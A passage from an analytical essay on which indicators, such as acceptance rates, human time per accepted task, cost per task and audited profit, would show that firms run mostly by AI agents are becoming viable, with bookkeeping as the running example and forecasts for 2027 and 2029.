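The choice of businesses also makes the results hard to apply to remote work. Shops and cafés depend on physical labor that agents can't do, so their losses are only weak evidence that an agent-run bookkeeping practice, where all the work is done on computers, would lose money. But mistakes in a snack order cost less and are easier to spot than mistakes in a client's accounts. Ratliff's company was closer to office work, but it used older agents, was tested for a few months, and didn't handle clients' accounts.

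A better test would give agents a few dozen paying bookkeeping clients for a full tax year and record every hour people spent helping. Pion could make such tests easier to run, but they would be informative only if the owners published their failures too. Andon Labs has set a good example at its shop, where screens show sales to the dollar.

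## Which indicators would show that mostly-agent firms are becoming viable?

The best evidence would be a few dozen unrelated firms that pay for every hour of human help and still stay profitable for a year. No public source seems to track this, and the evidence would come late. The best early sign is a fall in the human time spent on each piece of work that a client accepts. When that time falls below half of what people would need without agents, a firm can run mostly on agents. Whether it is viable depends on its computing costs, the cost of its mistakes, and its competitors' prices.

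### What makes an indicator good

A good indicator changes before mostly-agent firms become viable, or as they do, and is hard to game. An AI company can raise a test score by training on similar tasks, but a bookkeeping firm would find it much harder to fake a year of audited accounts.

An indicator should also read differently if the skeptics are right. METR's time horizon does poorly here, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly too. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

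odds after = odds before × P(reading if such firms are coming) / P(reading if the skeptics are right)

Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent expectation that viable mostly-agent firms will be common by 2030. They think METR's horizon has a 90 percent chance of reaching a working month by the end of 2027 if such firms will be common, and a 70 percent chance if they won't. If the horizon does reach a month by then, their confidence should rise only from 50 to 56 percent. Suppose they also think there is a 60 percent chance that ten bookkeeping practices will report an audited year of profit if such firms will be common, and a 5 percent chance if they won't. Those reports alone should raise their confidence from 50 to 92 percent.

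Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns forecasters about "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. METR's newer tests of judgment partly address this problem. Kapoor welcomed them and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Good scores on those tasks would therefore be stronger evidence against the skeptics than another doubling on coding problems.

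It also helps to decide what level of an indicator would count as evidence before the results arrive, because surprising results tempt both sides to change what they would accept as proof. In January 2026, for example, Cotra put the 80th percentile of her forecast for the year's longest time horizon at about 40 hours. By March, the confidence interval for the leading model already extended to 66 hours.

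### Capability

The staffing condition is that agents do more than half of the work. This requires an acceptance rate above 55 percent if review takes 5 percent of the original working time, and above 77 percent if it takes 27 percent, as it did on GDPval. The best result on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety plans to keep adding major new models to the index, so it should remain useful for tracking progress.

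A company's own work is a harder test because nobody has prepared it for an AI model. An 80 percent success rate meets the staffing condition if review takes less than 30 percent of the original time, so the 80 percent horizon is roughly the longest task a company could give an AI on those terms. OpenAI's October figures imply that this horizon is about 16 minutes. Naam calculates that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as those at OpenAI and Google.

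Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and removes the tasks that models have mastered. The number of tasks removed is a more useful indicator than the pass rate. By October, Hong and colleagues had reported one removal.

None of these measures covers a whole job. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes this point about the Remote Labor Index and similar tests. The missing measurement is how an agent performs in its sixth month in a job compared with its first. An employer could keep an agent on one client's accounts for six months, then give the next month's accounts both to that agent and to a fresh copy of the same model without the first agent's notes and memories. If the experienced agent's work needs less correction, the difference comes from what it learned on the job. Comparing the agent only with its own first month would be misleading,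 because the AI company might have upgraded the model in the meantime.

### What each accepted piece of work costs

Human minutes per accepted piece should include time spent instructing the agent, checking its work and redoing whatever fails. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one way to measure this. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

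People took 45 percent less time with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, and the reduction compared with working without AI could be larger. If Opus 4.6 made people even 10 percent faster than they would have been unaided, Fable 5 would have cut their unaided time by half. But this was a single task, and a computer can measure how fast a script runs. Work that is harder to measure, such as reviewing accounts for a contractor who can't say exactly what is wrong with them, may not speed up as much.

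Logs of active time can also miss human work. A founder may correct accounts at night without recording the time, or clients may find the mistakes themselves. A firm that counts only its reviewers' hours would look more automated than it is.

The cost per accepted piece of work is the cost of all attempts, including review and mistakes, divided by the number that pass. An agent breaks even when that cost falls below what a person would charge. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8 percent, so its computing cost was at most about $950 per accepted project. The median project cost $200 when a professional did it, according to Scale. At the same budget, an acceptance rate of 62.5 percent would lower the maximum computing cost to $240 per accepted project.

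Combining the best model's acceptance rate with a cheap model's price can make this figure look too good. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on a widely used set of benchmarks, or about $35 an hour at list prices. Kan and colleagues think many tasks already don't justify the cost. List prices may be subsidized, so a firm should check whether it would still make money running an openly available model on rented hardware.

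The cost of mistakes is the hardest to observe, because some appear only at an audit. In the bookkeeping example, with a 62.5 percent acceptance rate, a mostly-agent practice saves about $151 per set of accounts compared with bookkeepers who use AI. If clients' standards rise enough to halve that acceptance rate, the saving falls to about $36. Extra losses from missed mistakes would reduce these savings, and at $50 a set they would wipe out the smaller one.

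Insurers could observe these losses across many firms, so if they covered agents' mistakes at about the price they charge ordinary practices, that would be good evidence that the losses are manageable. A policy's exclusions matter more than its price. A practice that prepares 2,400 sets of accounts a year would save roughly $86,000 to $362,000, so it could afford a much higher premium, but many clients might refuse to use it if its policy excluded work done by AI.

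### Firms and markets

A year of profit is a demanding test because it includes a tax season, slow months and time for mistakes to surface. The accounts should include the founders' time at market wages and computing at full price, without free credits. Ideally, firms would register before the year begins and publish their results even if they fail, so that the failures are counted too.

Customer renewals would provide evidence sooner than firm survival rates. If 90 percent of an accounting practice's 200 clients renew after their first tax season, the margin of error from chance alone is about 4 percentage points, so a single practice can produce a useful result. Measuring first-year survival that precisely would take nearly 400 firms, assuming about 80 percent of ordinary new firms survive. Renewals can mislead too, since some clients will tolerate mediocre accounts at a very low price.

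Success also has to spread beyond software. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors that earn a high return on the best models. If they are right, AI companies could grow enormously while bookkeeping practices, insurance brokers and estate agents still relied on people for most of their work.

The table lists the eight indicators that best meet the criteria. Levels marked "derived" come from the staffing condition or the break-even calculation, and the others are judgments.

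| Indicator | Latest reading | Level that would count as evidence | What could mislead | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate on whole projects | 15.8%, July 2026 | 55–77%, depending on review time (derived) | Many projects are in design and media | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| 80% horizon on a company's own work | About 16 minutes at OpenAI, October 2026 (estimate) | 8 hours (judgment) | Staff choose which work to delegate | OpenAI gives success rates, from which others can estimate it |
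| Sixth month in a job compared with the first | None | Half of a new employee's improvement (judgment) | Model upgrades during the test | Nobody |
| Human time per accepted piece | 56% of unaided time on GDPval, late 2025 (estimate) | Under 50% (derived) | Help that nobody records | Nobody regularly; METR has run a pilot |
| Cost per accepted piece | Up to $950 in computing, against a $200 human price | Below the human price, including review and errors (derived) | Subsidized computing | Nobody directly; the Remote Labor Index allows an estimate |
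| Extra losses from errors | No public figure | Under $36–151 per set of accounts (derived, bookkeeping example) | Mistakes that surface years later | Insurers hold such records privately |
| A year of profit with all human labor counted | None; Andon Labs' shop used up $40,000 in about five months | 30 unrelated firms in at least three industries (judgment) | Failed firms that nobody counts | Nobody regularly |
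| Customers who renew after a year | No public figure | Within 5 points of comparable human-run firms (judgment) | Very low prices | Firms hold this privately |

Human time per accepted piece of work deserves the most attention. It reflects improvements in models, review speed and knowledge of the client, and a firm could report it every month.

### Why popular signals are weak

Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI can understate its effect on jobs as well as exaggerate it. A new mostly-agent firm doesn't need to lay anyone off. If it takes clients from an older firm, the older firm may attribute the resulting layoffs to weak sales.

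Funding rounds show what investors expect. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, but Stanford HAI reports that it was heavily concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals. Funding can also hide that a firm isn't viable, because a firm with enough investor money can sell its services below cost for years.

Revenue per employee leaves out contractors and computing. A better measure is revenue minus payments to suppliers, divided by all the human hours behind the work, including those of founders and contractors.

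Labor's share of national income would be a poor indicator because it would move too late and for too many other reasons. If mostly-agent firms produced 1 percent of national income and paid 10 percent of it to workers, while other firms paid 60 percent, labor's share would fall by only half a percentage point. Higher profits at chipmakers could cause the same fall even if no mostly-agent firms existed.

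### What existing trackers miss

The most relevant public project is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's AI Economic Indicators. One of its three parts tracks employment at firms that stayed in the payroll data throughout the five years to April 2026. This keeps the sample consistent, but it excludes every firm founded since the spring of 2021, the group in which mostly-agent firms are most likely to appear. It also excludes any established firm that mostly-agent firms drove out of business.

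The lab's second tracker looks for explosive economic growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven of its 12 indicators showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two was capital's share of income, but that share has been rising for a long time. Growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently the economy uses labor and capital, was in line with recent levels. Mostly-agent firms could become viable long before they affected such figures. For example, if 10,000 bookkeeping practices each employed three people instead of thirty, that would eliminate 270,000 jobs, less than 0.2 percent of American employment.

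The third part collects surveys on AI adoption, including one of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most such surveys measure whether people or firms use AI, which doesn't distinguish a contractor who drafts emails with a chatbot from a firm run almost entirely by agents.

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer because it distinguishes between people fully delegating a task to Claude and collaborating with it. But it covers only one company's products, and people don't always accept the work they get back. If a bookkeeper delegates the same reconciliation three times and then does it by hand, the index could record three delegated tasks.

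Official business surveys have better samples but tend to miss the smallest firms. The European Union's annual survey of technology use covers firms with at least ten people, so it would leave out a firm staffed by AI agents and three human reviewers. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey includes small employers but not businesses without employees. Researchers would learn more from asking how many hours people spent checking or redoing AI work than from another question about whether a firm uses AI.

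Much academic work has a similar gap. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most rely heavily on the US government's lists of occupational tasks. Those lists help identify which jobs AI might affect, but they don't show whether a client accepted the AI's work.

Epoch AI's proposal for tracking the automation of AI research could be adapted to other jobs. It breaks the work into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of the task and a person supervises and approves the result. A version for bookkeeping would need to weight each rating by the hours the task takes.

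Firms could also let outsiders inspect their records. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that this is possible and that the public may learn little from it. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. An auditor could use similar terms to verify a firm's human hours without revealing its clients.

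### What the forecasts imply for 2027 and 2029

The forecasters have not predicted levels for most of these indicators, so the levels here are inferred from their views. The fast view is that AI will probably be able to do all white-collar work by about the end of 2027. The slow view is that agents will still need people for most office work at the end of the decade.

The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose about 7.3-fold in the nine months to July 2026. If they kept rising at that pace, the best acceptance rate would reach 89 percent by the end of 2027. At a quarter of that pace, it would be 32 percent at the end of 2027 and 64 percent at the end of 2029. The faster projection is optimistic because part of the past rise may have come from larger budgets and better software.

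OpenAI's in-house horizon is less favorable. It would have to double about every three months to reach eight hours by the end of 2027. If it doubles every five months, it will be just under two hours by then, and if it doubles every 19 months, it will be about 27 minutes.

| Indicator | Fast view, end of 2027 | Slow view, end of 2027 | Fast view, end of 2029 | Slow view, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
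| Best acceptance rate on the Remote Labor Index | About 90% | About 30% | Nearly 100% | About 65% |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work | 8 hours or more | Under 30 minutes | Weeks | About an hour |
| Human time per accepted piece of office work | Under half in several fields | Over half in nearly all fields | Under a tenth in many fields | Under half in a few narrow services |
| Firms with a year of audited profit | A handful | None or almost none | Hundreds, in many industries | A few, mainly in software and customer service |

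At the end of 2027, profit records will do little to help readers choose between the views, because a practice founded in mid-2027, when the fast view expects much better agents, could not complete a profitable year until mid-2028. But the number of minutes people spend on each piece of accepted work could be measured within a month or two of its opening.

A lack of profitable mostly-agent firms by the end of 2029 would be strong evidence against the fast view, unless customers were using agents directly instead of hiring firms. If agents became good enough, for example, a building contractor could use one for its bookkeeping and stop paying a bookkeeping practice. Agents would then be doing the bookkeeping even though few mostly-agent bookkeeping firms existed.

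Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits a mixture of the two views, with high acceptance rates but few such firms. In that case, the new firms' records would help explain why there are so few. If people spent little time on each set of accounts but the firms attracted few clients, the likely obstacle would be trust, liability or regulation. If people were still redoing half the accounts despite the agents' excellent test scores, the agents would probably lack context that the tests had supplied.
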